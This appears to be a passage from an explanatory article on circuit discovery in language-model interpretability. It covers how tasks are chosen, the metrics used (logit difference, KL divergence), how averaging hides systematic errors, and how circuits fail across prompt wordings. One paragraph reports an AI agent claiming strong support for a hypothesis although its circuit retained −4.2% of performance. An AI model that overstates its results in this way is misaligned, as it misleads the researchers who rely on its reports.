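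The model must also usually succeed at the task. If it gives the right and wrong answers equal logits on both the original and the partner prompts, the denominator in the faithfulness formula is zero and the score is undefined. Rai and colleagues write that a circuit study is "only meaningful for behaviors the model reliably exhibits". This severely limits which behaviours can be studied in small models such as GPT-2 small, which most of the early circuit work used. When Mueller and colleagues tested it on the tasks in their benchmark, it got 92% of indirect object prompts right, 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about colours, 3% of school science questions and none of the addition problems.

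The requirement makes it hard to study mistakes and occasional behaviours. Suppose a model invents a citation in one answer out of fifty. A dataset of its successes contains no examples of this, and a dataset of all its answers contains too few to affect the average. Researchers could treat the mistake as the behaviour, but they would first need prompts that trigger it reliably.

### What the explanation requires

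An algorithm will return a circuit for any dataset and score that meet these five requirements. Researchers also want the behaviour to follow a simple rule, because they can then produce thousands of prompts with known answers and work out what to look for inside the model. If the rule is to cross out the repeated name, some component must detect the repetition, and researchers can test the candidates one by one. Without a rule, they may have a list of several hundred connections and no hypothesis about any of them.

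Wang and colleagues also preferred algorithmic tasks because these need discrete steps, which they thought were more likely to produce a circuit with discrete components. They expected a single circuit to produce most of the behaviour, whereas a vaguer behaviour might come from many circuits at once. They suspected that most behaviours of language models come from large numbers of correlations and heuristics spread across many components, such as loose word associations that each contribute a little to the prediction.

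Researchers chose the task they studied because they expected it to have a circuit with distinct parts. If they were right, this choice affects what kind of mechanism they find. Finding such a circuit there is therefore weak evidence that other behaviours have one too.

For a similar reason, researchers prefer patterns that are frequent in training text. Training rewards a model for predicting that text, which pushes the model to devote a lot of its capacity to common patterns. Nanda expected this to make their circuits easier to find. Redwood was less interested in inputs that never occur in training. This preference excludes behaviour in unfamiliar situations, as well as what models learn later, when developers train them to hold conversations and follow instructions. GPT-2 small had no such later training and learned only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

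### Four behaviours put to the test

Two of the behaviours in the following table meet all seven requirements, and two are everyday uses of a language model. For subject-verb agreement, the prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. The summary condenses a one-page news article into a paragraph. The cautious tone is one an assistant might use to answer a question about household chemicals.

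| Requirement | Indirect object | Subject-verb agreement | Summarising a page | Choosing a cautious tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number to score | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | Only a mark for the finished summary | Only a mark for the finished reply |
| One output position | Yes | Yes | No, a hundred tokens or more | No, the tone runs through the reply |
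| Right answer and natural wrong one | "Mary", "John" | "are", "is" | Many good summaries, countless bad ones | Many cautious wordings |
| Partner prompt of equal length | Swap one name | Replace "keys" with "key" | Possible for one fact at a time | Possible for some questions |
| Model usually succeeds | Yes, even GPT-2 small | Yes, even GPT-2 small | Only more capable models | Models trained as assistants |
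| Simple rule known in advance | Name the person mentioned once | Match the subject, not the nearest noun | None | None |
| Frequent in training text | Yes | Yes | Partly, as abstracts and news summaries | Partly, as medical or safety advice |

A researcher who wants a circuit for summarising has to reduce the behaviour to a choice between single tokens. Suppose an article reports that a company's profits rose. The researcher could write the start of a summary, "The company's profits", and measure the logit of "rose" minus the logit of "fell". The partner prompt would contain the same article with "fell" in place of "rose". This experiment meets the requirements and would probably produce a circuit. But the circuit would show only how the model looks up one fact in a long text. Most of summarising is deciding what to mention, and the researcher has already made that decision by starting the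 summary with profits.

Tone is especially hard to measure with a single-token score. The question "Is it safe to mix bleach with vinegar?" needs a careful answer and "Is it safe to mix oil with vinegar?" does not, so a researcher could use them as a contrasting pair. The obvious score is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". But a component that raises this score might make the reply more cautious, or it might only carry the information that bleach and vinegar produce a toxic gas, since a blunt reply and a careful one can both begin with "No". The researcher could instead compare the logits of "may" and "will" later in the sentence, but a model can be cautious without using "may" and can use the word for other reasons.

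*Conversations* (2025), a paper on steering how models converse, reduces conversational behaviour to the choice of a single token. Its diagnostic prompts give the model some context and a sentence to complete with one suitable token. The score is the logit of the desired token minus the logit of a prominent undesired one. This can be a reasonable way to find places in the model to intervene, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model produces a conversational manner over a whole reply.

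### Streetlight interpretability

In October 2022, Wang and colleagues described their own work as "streetlight interpretability". They meant that researchers choose behaviours they already know about, can see clearly and expect to succeed with, which favours behaviours that are easy to interpret. They thought the indirect object task was probably unrepresentative both of how easy interpretability is in general and of the behaviours people might want to understand.

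Later authors used the term more broadly. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits it to Casper (2023) and applies it to the study of AI systems "under only ideal conditions of maximal interpretability". It connects this with cherry-picking, which means basing an argument on a few convincing examples, and with testing techniques mainly on toy models and tasks. These are separate problems. Wang and colleagues avoided cherry-picking by testing their circuit on many sentences and reporting where it failed, but they chose a task that was likely to give good results.

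By 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues repeated the criticism, it applied to the field's standard procedure. They traced the problem to the definition of the task, because a person decides in advance what counts as one behaviour, and the model's own computation may not divide up the same way. They also worried that focusing on toy models and selected subtasks may reward methods that fail in realistic settings where safety matters.

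Nanda defended studying easy cases as a way to build up skills, tools and a stock of well-understood examples. At the time there were perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models, and Nanda wanted at least twenty. The defence is convincing for tools, since path patching came out of the indirect object study and researchers have used it on other tasks. It is less convincing for general conclusions, because twenty tasks that meet the same requirements are only a larger sample of the same kind of behaviour.

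### How the same tasks keep coming back

Researchers often test new methods on behaviours with known circuits, because the paired prompts for them already exist. Zhang and Nanda tested methodological choices in activation patching on factual recall, indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, docstring completion and simple arithmetic, all taken from earlier studies.

Mueller and colleagues tried to widen the range of tasks in their benchmark. They included indirect objects and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two sets of multiple-choice questions because researchers had not. In a footnote they warn that always studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", where methods improve on a few datasets but not in general. The private test set for indirect objects therefore contains names and objects that do not appear in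 the public data. The science questions did extend the range, as Mueller and colleagues knew of no earlier causal study of how models answer them. But the answer to every multiple-choice question is one of four letters, so the new tasks cover different subject matter and still have single-token answers.

Other researchers then adopted the benchmark. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* used its four tasks, and so did *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which proposes a better way to estimate the effects of components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) evaluates another new method on indirect objects, multiple-choice questions and subject-verb agreement, and calls these tasks established. It omits multiple choice for GPT-2 small on the grounds that the model has no circuit for it. Even *Can Language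 Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which is about explaining circuits after they have been found, presents the indirect object circuit as the landmark example of the field.

Software makes the familiar tasks even easier to study. With CircuitKIT, a researcher can find and evaluate a circuit for the indirect object task in four lines of code. CircuitKIT also includes tasks on greater-than comparisons, subject-verb agreement, gender bias and capital cities, along with some broader tests such as school mathematics problems. Seven of its thirteen algorithms have so far been validated only on GPT-2 with the indirect object task.

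CircuitKIT also automatically checks several of the requirements in datasets that it imports. Before any search begins, it tests whether the two halves of each pair have the same number of tokens, the answer is a single token, the model is right often enough and the logit difference is clear enough. It then rates the dataset green, yellow or red, where red means unsuitable for finding circuits. Following these ratings is sensible for anyone who wants a reliable result and has limited computing time. However, a researcher who does so will drop the behaviours that rate poorly before learning anything about them, and nobody will publish the failed attempts.

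The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar behaviours is clearest in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system that checks AI agents' interpretability research by rerunning the code. In one part of the test, agents replicated ten "well-established benchmarks", including indirect objects, greater-than, gendered pronouns, docstrings, repeated sequences and balanced brackets. Of the ten, only acronym prediction involves several output tokens in a row. For another part, the researchers wrote ten open questions about behaviours with no established circuit, such as how models represent sarcasm, recognise that a question has no answer, correct for typing errors, judge whether an action is wrong, or express uncertainty.

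The open questions are closer to what a user or a safety researcher would want to know, but the answers are hard to check. One agent reported a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen components. The agents also failed on well-studied behaviours. In the indirect object replication, one concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A reader can compare that claim with the published 26-head circuit, but no such reference exists for sarcasm or uncertainty.

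## What does an average logit difference hide?

Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect object task as an average logit difference of 3.56. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes anything that affects both equally, and averaging hides variation between sentences. Researchers keep the components that change the average difference, so the circuit can leave out components whose effects are lost in the subtraction or averaging.

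### Which name, and why a name at all

In the earlier example with a three-token vocabulary, the logits were 5 for "Mary", 4 for "the" and 2 for "John". Suppose that one attention head adds 2 to the logit of both names, perhaps because people usually give things to people. Without this head, the logits are 3 for "Mary", 4 for "the" and 0 for "John". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is still 3, but the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 71% to 27%, and "the" is now the most likely next token. Because removing the head doesn't change the logit difference, a search that relies on this metric would leave the head out of the circuit.

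Such heads could have a large effect in the real model. An average logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. On a typical sentence, about half of the probability goes to tokens that are neither name. The circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why the two names together get about half of the probability rather than a tenth or nearly all of it.

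The ablation also hides how the model decides that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. These averages remove the information about which name occurs twice but keep whatever the sentences have in common, including, as Wang and colleagues point out, "the fact that a head is outputting a name". The rest of the model therefore still contributes this information, even when the circuit is supposed to be working alone. Miller and colleagues advise researchers who want the circuit to include this decision to replace activations with zeros, which removes the shared information too. However, Wang and colleagues had tried zeros and got noisy results.

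Miller and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program, so whether the connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the kind of replacement. An earlier comparison had run search algorithms with the first kind and scored them against a reference circuit that assumed the second, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

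Methods that do not subtract a rival answer show the parts of the computation that a logit difference hides. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They drew attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to one output on one prompt and how these features influenced each other. (A feature is a unit of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept.) They report that a large fraction of the active features and connections on a typical prompt are "boring". When the model adds two numbers, for example, many features only represent that the prompt is about numbers, and many others make every number more likely as the next token. The model needs these features to answer at all, but they do not determine which number it gives.

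In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals in general, it gave an answer that was not a capital. A researcher who scored this prompt by the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" would find the Dallas features but could easily miss the general capital features, because they raise both logits.

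### Why researchers subtract anyway

Zhang and Nanda use a similar example to defend the logit difference. They imagine a head that raises the logits of all names, and argue that it is important but should not count as part of the indirect object circuit. If it did, the same head would appear in the circuit for every task whose answer is a name, and would not help explain how the model does this one. The logit difference measures how strongly the model prefers one name over the other, so it misleads only when a reader takes the circuit as an explanation of the whole prediction.

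The logit difference also detects harmful components as easily as helpful ones. The table adds a second head to the example, which lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1, much as the negative name movers do. It compares the logit difference with the probability of the right answer and the KL divergence.

| | Full model | Without the head that adds 2 to both names | Without the head that takes 1 from "Mary" |
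|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of "Mary", "John" and "the" | 5, 2, 4 | 3, 0, 4 | 6, 2, 4 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 71% | 27% | 87% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

The KL divergence detects both heads, but it is never negative, so it does not show whether removing a head helped or harmed the right answer. The probability shows the direction, but it cannot fall below zero, which limits how large a harmful effect can look. Zhang and Nanda patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on 500 indirect object sentences and flagged every head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In their corrupted prompts, the original right name had an average probability of only 3%, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 2.2 points and was missed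 because the cut-off was 2.7, whereas the logit difference identified both. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, the right name had a probability of about 0.05%, and the probability score missed both heads.

The choice of score can also change a study's main conclusion. Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the output of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Measured by probability, the effects at the last token of the name added up to 4.33 times the effects at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was only 1.22. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise, as Meng and colleagues did, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle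 tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. The last token contributes under both scores, but its special status in the original account depends partly on the use of probability.

The two scores differ because the same change in a logit can change the probability a lot or a little, depending on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, and when the scores conflict, they trust the logit difference most.

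Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit has gone up or because the wrong answer's has gone down. On the corrupted prompt in the example, the model strongly favours "John", and the logit difference is −3. If a patch simply damages the model so that every token gets about the same logit, the difference rises to about 0, which counts as an effect of 0.5. A head that carried half of the relevant information would get the same result. They advise researchers to check the logit of each answer separately.

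Harmful components cause a related problem when researchers add up a circuit's effects. A circuit that contains only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's logit difference. This may partly explain why the 13-head version of the indirect object circuit, which omits the negative name movers, came closer to the full model's score than the 26-head version. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem as unsolved. Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence to address it, because that metric penalises deviations in either direction.

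However, the KL divergence is prone to rounding errors. Most connections in a model matter so little that these errors can be large compared with their scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) mention numerical trouble with it in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) measured the errors on several classic circuit tasks. The errors affect scores below about one millionth, which changes which minor connections pass the threshold for inclusion in a circuit but hardly alters the ranking of the most important ones. The problem is worse in larger models, where typical scores are smaller.

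### What averaging removes

A circuit can match the model's average score without matching its score on any sentence. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 2 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on the first and 4 on the second. Both average 3, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful when researchers compare the averages. If they instead average the size of the gap on each sentence, they get 2 rather than 0. Wang and colleagues compared the averages, and their circuit does much less well when the gaps are measured sentence by sentence.

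The researchers knew that the logit difference varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40%, but had no good hypothesis to explain why. They suspected that the meaning of the sentence plays a part. For example, "decided to give a bone to" could be followed by "a dog", while a kiss is more likely to go to a person. They also thought that the model might handle different templates with slightly different circuits. They could not tell, because they had averaged every experiment over the whole set of sentences. They concluded that they had probably found the circuit that was most active across the set.

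One of them later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method developed at Redwood Research. Causal scrubbing replaces internal values with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference, so the model's score should stay about the same if the hypothesis is right. This test scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit and none inside it, and let the MLP layers run normally. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A stricter version, which preserved only the direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit, kept 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 percentage points.

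The circuit evidently captures some relevant information, since a model without any would score about zero. But 50% is well short of the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, and the logit difference in the first test had a standard deviation of 2.13, larger than its average of 1.85. If the scores followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name in about a fifth of the sentences, while the full model does so in fewer than one in a hundred.

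Even causal scrubbing can miss errors that cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives two examples in which scrubbing under a wrong hypothesis makes the model do better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average matches the original model's and the hypothesis passes.

Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread with the original type of test. For each prompt, they calculated the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the indirect object circuit reproduced. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The average itself depends on the order of calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before calculating the percentage, and calculating a percentage for each prompt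 before averaging gave a substantially higher result. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first.

Wu and colleagues argue that this variation is "largely benign". Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can become very large when its denominator, the full model's score, is close to zero. If the model prefers the right answer by 0.01 logits and the circuit prefers it by 1, the circuit reproduces 10,000% of the model's score, although they differ by less than one logit. To check whether this explains the extreme values, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, which rules out distortion from averaging over prompts. They used subject-verb agreement, indirect object and greater-than tasks. In their main example, an agreement prompt, a circuit with 31 connections differed from the model's score by 27%, but some larger circuits differed by about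 80 times that score. The worst ratios nearly always came from prompts on which the model's score was close to zero, and on those prompts the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than usual.

This explains the outliers well, but it does not show that a single averaged circuit describes every sentence, because Wu and colleagues gave each prompt its own circuit. They also want researchers to be more lenient when judging prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer, which are the prompts where it is closest to making a mistake.

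Some of the mistakes follow a pattern that the average hides. The indirect object templates, names, places and objects allow about 9 million sentences in which the repeated name comes first, few enough to run GPT-2 small on all of them. The model gives the wrong name a higher logit in 1.348% of them, or more than 120,000 sentences. Many of these failures involve particular names. When Lisa is the giver and Katie should be the receiver, the average logit difference is 0.02, so the two names get almost equal logits on average. For the other possible receivers, the average is 1.82. The average is also low, between 0.20 and 0.28, when Lisa is the giver and the receiver should be Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large fail far less often, in 0.044% and 0.064% of the sentences, and a simple search found no comparable pattern in their failures.

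A researcher who looks only at the average score or the success rate would miss that the model cannot reliably do this task for Lisa and Katie. The circuit's explanation does not predict this failure either, because crossing out the repeated name should work equally well for any pair of names.

### Are the failures only noise?

Circuit researchers usually focus on prompts the model answers correctly. The factual recall studies filtered out the failures, and in the indirect object study failures were too rare to change the average logit difference much.

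The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains why its method compares average performance rather than the full range of outputs. If noise causes some of a model's behaviour, a complete explanation would have to account for the noise. Researchers would even have to explain a model with random weights, which does "nothing interesting". A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that someone may want to know why a model performs well on test data in order to predict whether it will also perform well on new data. An explanation of the good performance is enough for that, but a measure such as the KL divergence would penalise it for leaving out random interference.

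The argument depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to predict or prevent failures needs to explain them, and an account of how the model succeeds may not help. The argument also assumes that the failures are random, which researchers can test.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect object sentences and checked whether several circuits chose the same name as the model. The model got 884 sentences wrong. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, where the circuit usually gave the right answer. The circuit's faithfulness by the standard ratio was 0.956, which did not reveal this difference. The best automatically found circuit, with about 6,500 connections, reproduced only 41.7% of the errors, even though the search for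 it aimed to match the model's full output distribution rather than the right answer.

The rarity of errors alone does not explain why the circuits miss them. On a set of difficult science questions, 38% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit in one of Google's Gemma models were errors. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Another possible explanation is that models tend to make mistakes when undecided, and a small disturbance can change any close decision. To test this, the researchers compared errors with right answers on which the model was equally undecided. The gap shrank or disappeared for some of the science questions, but for indirect objects it remained in every setting they tried.

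They then searched for the missing parts of the indirect object circuit among more than 3,500 possible additions, each a particular head at a particular position, and selected 63. On 26,000 new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Randomly chosen extensions of the same kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, and an extension that only shifted the circuit's answers towards the wrong name reproduced 20%.

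The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and the researchers traced the cause of some of them. The additional heads bring in information about the object, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. To check this, the researchers replaced the activations carrying information about the object with those from a sentence where the object was a snack. For "gave a bone to", for example, they used the activations from "gave a snack to". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The result supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion about meaning, although it does not show which aspect of the object matters. In a smaller group of errors, heads in the first layer alter the representation of the right name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it.

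At least for this task, many of the errors are systematic. They come from computations that looked irrelevant under the averaged score, and the same added heads reproduce them on new sentences. The remaining quarter may be noise or have causes that the search missed.

Including the errors complicates the explanation, because the 63 additions more than triple the size of the original circuit to account for less than 1% of the sentences. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight in an automatic search, one method reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but its agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. The smaller circuit is reasonable for studying how GPT-2 small usually chooses between two names, but predicting when it will choose wrongly requires the larger one.

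## Do the circuits survive a change of wording?

The 15 templates behind the indirect object circuit differ in their opening words, places and objects, but in every sentence the right name occurs once and the wrong name occurs twice. The circuit depends on this pattern because it works by detecting the repeated name. To a human reader, "Mary" would still be the obvious answer if the text mentioned Mary a second time. Researchers have changed this and many other features of the prompts to test whether the same circuit still explains the model's behaviour.

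### Repeating the other name

Wang and colleagues used their own circuit to design prompts that should confuse GPT-2 small. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so repetition no longer distinguishes them. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

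Any extra sentence might confuse the model, so the researchers also ran a control in which the inserted sentence mentions John instead. The error rate was 0.4%, and the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64. The drop in performance therefore comes from repeating the correct name, as expected from the circuit.

However, the crossing-out rule predicts a worse result, because removing every name that occurs twice would leave no name and no basis for preferring Mary. The model still chose Mary in more than three quarters of the prompts, and a logit difference of 1.23 means that "Mary" was about 3.4 times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand why. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which cannot happen in the original sentences. They also conceded that someone could have found these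 confusing prompts without knowing the circuit.

Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied prompts like these in more detail by running the published circuit on sentences in which the right name occurs two or three times. The rule should fail on both, but GPT-2 small handles them, and the circuit does so suspiciously well. Its faithfulness was 0.895 on ordinary prompts, 1.285 when the right name occurred twice and 2.586 when it occurred three times. In the last case, the circuit favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model did.

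They trace this to the knockout procedure. The circuit contains each head only at the positions where it mattered in the original templates. The heads that detect repetition mattered at the second "John", so the researchers replace those heads' output with an average everywhere else. The circuit therefore still receives the signal that "John" is repeated, but the ablation removes the signal that "Mary" is, so the circuit gets the answer right. The full model receives both signals, and its preference for the right answer weakens. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the position of the second "John".

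They then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. These circuits reused every head from the original and added only 10 or 20 connections, but the rule that was supposed to describe what the heads do no longer held.

### A circuit for every prompt

Nainani and colleagues looked for one circuit per type of prompt, but Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method needs only one run of the model and no partner prompt. They start from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct name. For each attention head among these, they look for a small set of incoming signals whose removal would push the head's attention below a threshold. They then do the same for the heads that produced those signals, and so on back to the input.

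They used 15 wordings, each with the right name first or second, and 100 prompts for each combination, which makes 3,000 prompts. For every prompt that the model answered correctly, they compared the circuit with the circuits for the other prompts. Their measure of similarity, like that of several studies below, is the overlap between two circuits:

overlap = number of parts in both circuits ÷ number of parts in at least one of them

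Two circuits with 100 parts each that share 50 of them have an overlap of 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33.

The prompts fell into groups with similar circuits, but the groups differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split by the order of the names, with sentences that begin "Mary and John" in one group and those that begin "John and Mary" in another. In Pythia-160M, an open model of about the same size and design, the circuits grouped by wording, and the order of the names made little difference. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, neither factor separated the circuits cleanly, and circuits for the same wording were hardly more alike than circuits for any two prompts. Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task. They propose describing each group by the circuit that is most similar on average to the others in it.

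How different the circuits look depends on how finely one compares them. The groups were sharply distinct when the researchers recorded which signal passed along each connection, and much less so when they compared only components or connections. Some heads also take over a similar role from other heads when the group changes. These results are compatible with what Nainani and colleagues found, because two prompts can use the same heads to carry different information.

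Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on templates with a different method. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that share a task but not a template. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

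Some of these templates differ by more than wording. In "The keys from the cabinet", the next verb should agree with the first noun. In "The keys that the man", it should agree with the second, as in "The keys that the man holds". Both count as subject-verb agreement, but a rule such as "match the nearest noun" works only for the second template, so a model may well handle them differently.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of ways. They also conclude that interventions based on a circuit may fail on untested templates. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs when they patched it on another.

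Thousands of differently worded sentences could still share a handful of circuits, and the groups that Franco and colleagues found are some evidence for this. But a few dozen handwritten templates cannot show how many groups ordinary text would produce.

Wu and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, training models so that most of their weights are zero. Earlier work had found that such sparse models have smaller circuits, perhaps because training forces them to use the same circuit for every template. On two tasks about Python code, sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but on the task of choosing the right closing quotation mark, the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount. The templates may therefore share more parts only because the model has fewer parts to use.

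### Trying each circuit on the other prompts

Low overlap shows that two circuits contain different connections, but not whether one could replace the other. To test this directly, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, sentence structure or vocabulary while keeping the rule the same. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and "entity binding", in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and then names one box.

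For each variant, they searched for a circuit using 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's connections. They then ran this circuit on 200 test prompts from another variant and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on that variant. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if its faithfulness was lower by more than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts. The median allowance was 5.6 percentage points.

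The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other's prompts, and in 7 pairs neither did.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
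| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven failures in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them, one in each of the three models, come from replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", although a person would apply the same rule to both versions. GPT-2 small gets 99.8% of the letter prompts right, so they are not hard for it. But on those prompts the circuit found on names had a faithfulness of 0.56, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On the name prompts, the circuit found on letters scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found on names.

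Some of the other failures are marginal. For one pair of entity binding variants in Qwen2.5, one circuit clearly failed, reaching 0.63 where the dedicated circuit reached 0.93. In the opposite direction, the shortfall was 5.9 percentage points against an allowance of 5.3, so the pair counts as failing both ways because of a 0.6-point difference.

Most often, a circuit transferred in only one direction. In Qwen2.5, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.93. The circuit found on questions about the eighth box did not fall short of the dedicated circuit on questions about the first. One mechanism may include the other, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. The result for GPT-2 small agrees with the grouping by name order that Franco and colleagues found. A circuit found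 on sentences with the right name first scored 0.52 on sentences with the right name second, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those sentences. In the other direction, the scores were 0.55 and 0.59.

Some circuits survived real changes of wording. In Llama-3.1, a circuit found on prompts such as "10 + 50 =" scored 1.00 on prompts that express the addition in words, compared with 0.97 for the circuit found on those prompts. In the reverse test, the circuit found on the worded prompts scored 0.90 on the symbolic prompts, compared with 0.93 for the symbolic prompts' own circuit.

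### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues showed that a circuit found on a mixture of wordings doesn't necessarily score badly, even if the wordings involve different mechanisms, so the score may not reveal the difference. They mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers, ran the usual search, and tested the resulting circuit on each task separately. The table gives the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1.

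| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for it. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, not a newly discovered mechanism that they share.

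This can happen because each connection's importance is averaged over all the prompts. Suppose a connection has an importance of 0.8 on addition prompts and 0 on entity binding prompts. Its average over the mixture is 0.4, still far above that of a connection with an importance of 0.02 on every prompt. The important connections for both tasks therefore rank near the top. Llama-3.1 has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has room for both sets.

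In GPT-2 small, the researchers mixed indirect object prompts with repeated sequences. The circuit found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on indirect objects, while the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks. Even when indirect objects made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of the dedicated indirect object circuit.

Mixing does not always produce this result. With a cruder search method, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can merge mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score. This means that a high score on a set of templates could come from one mechanism or several.

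### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery, which adds a step to the usual workflow. Researchers first sort the prompts into groups that seem to involve similar computations, then search for a circuit in each group with the usual search method.

1. Estimate the importance of every connection for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
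3. Compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Search for a circuit in each group.

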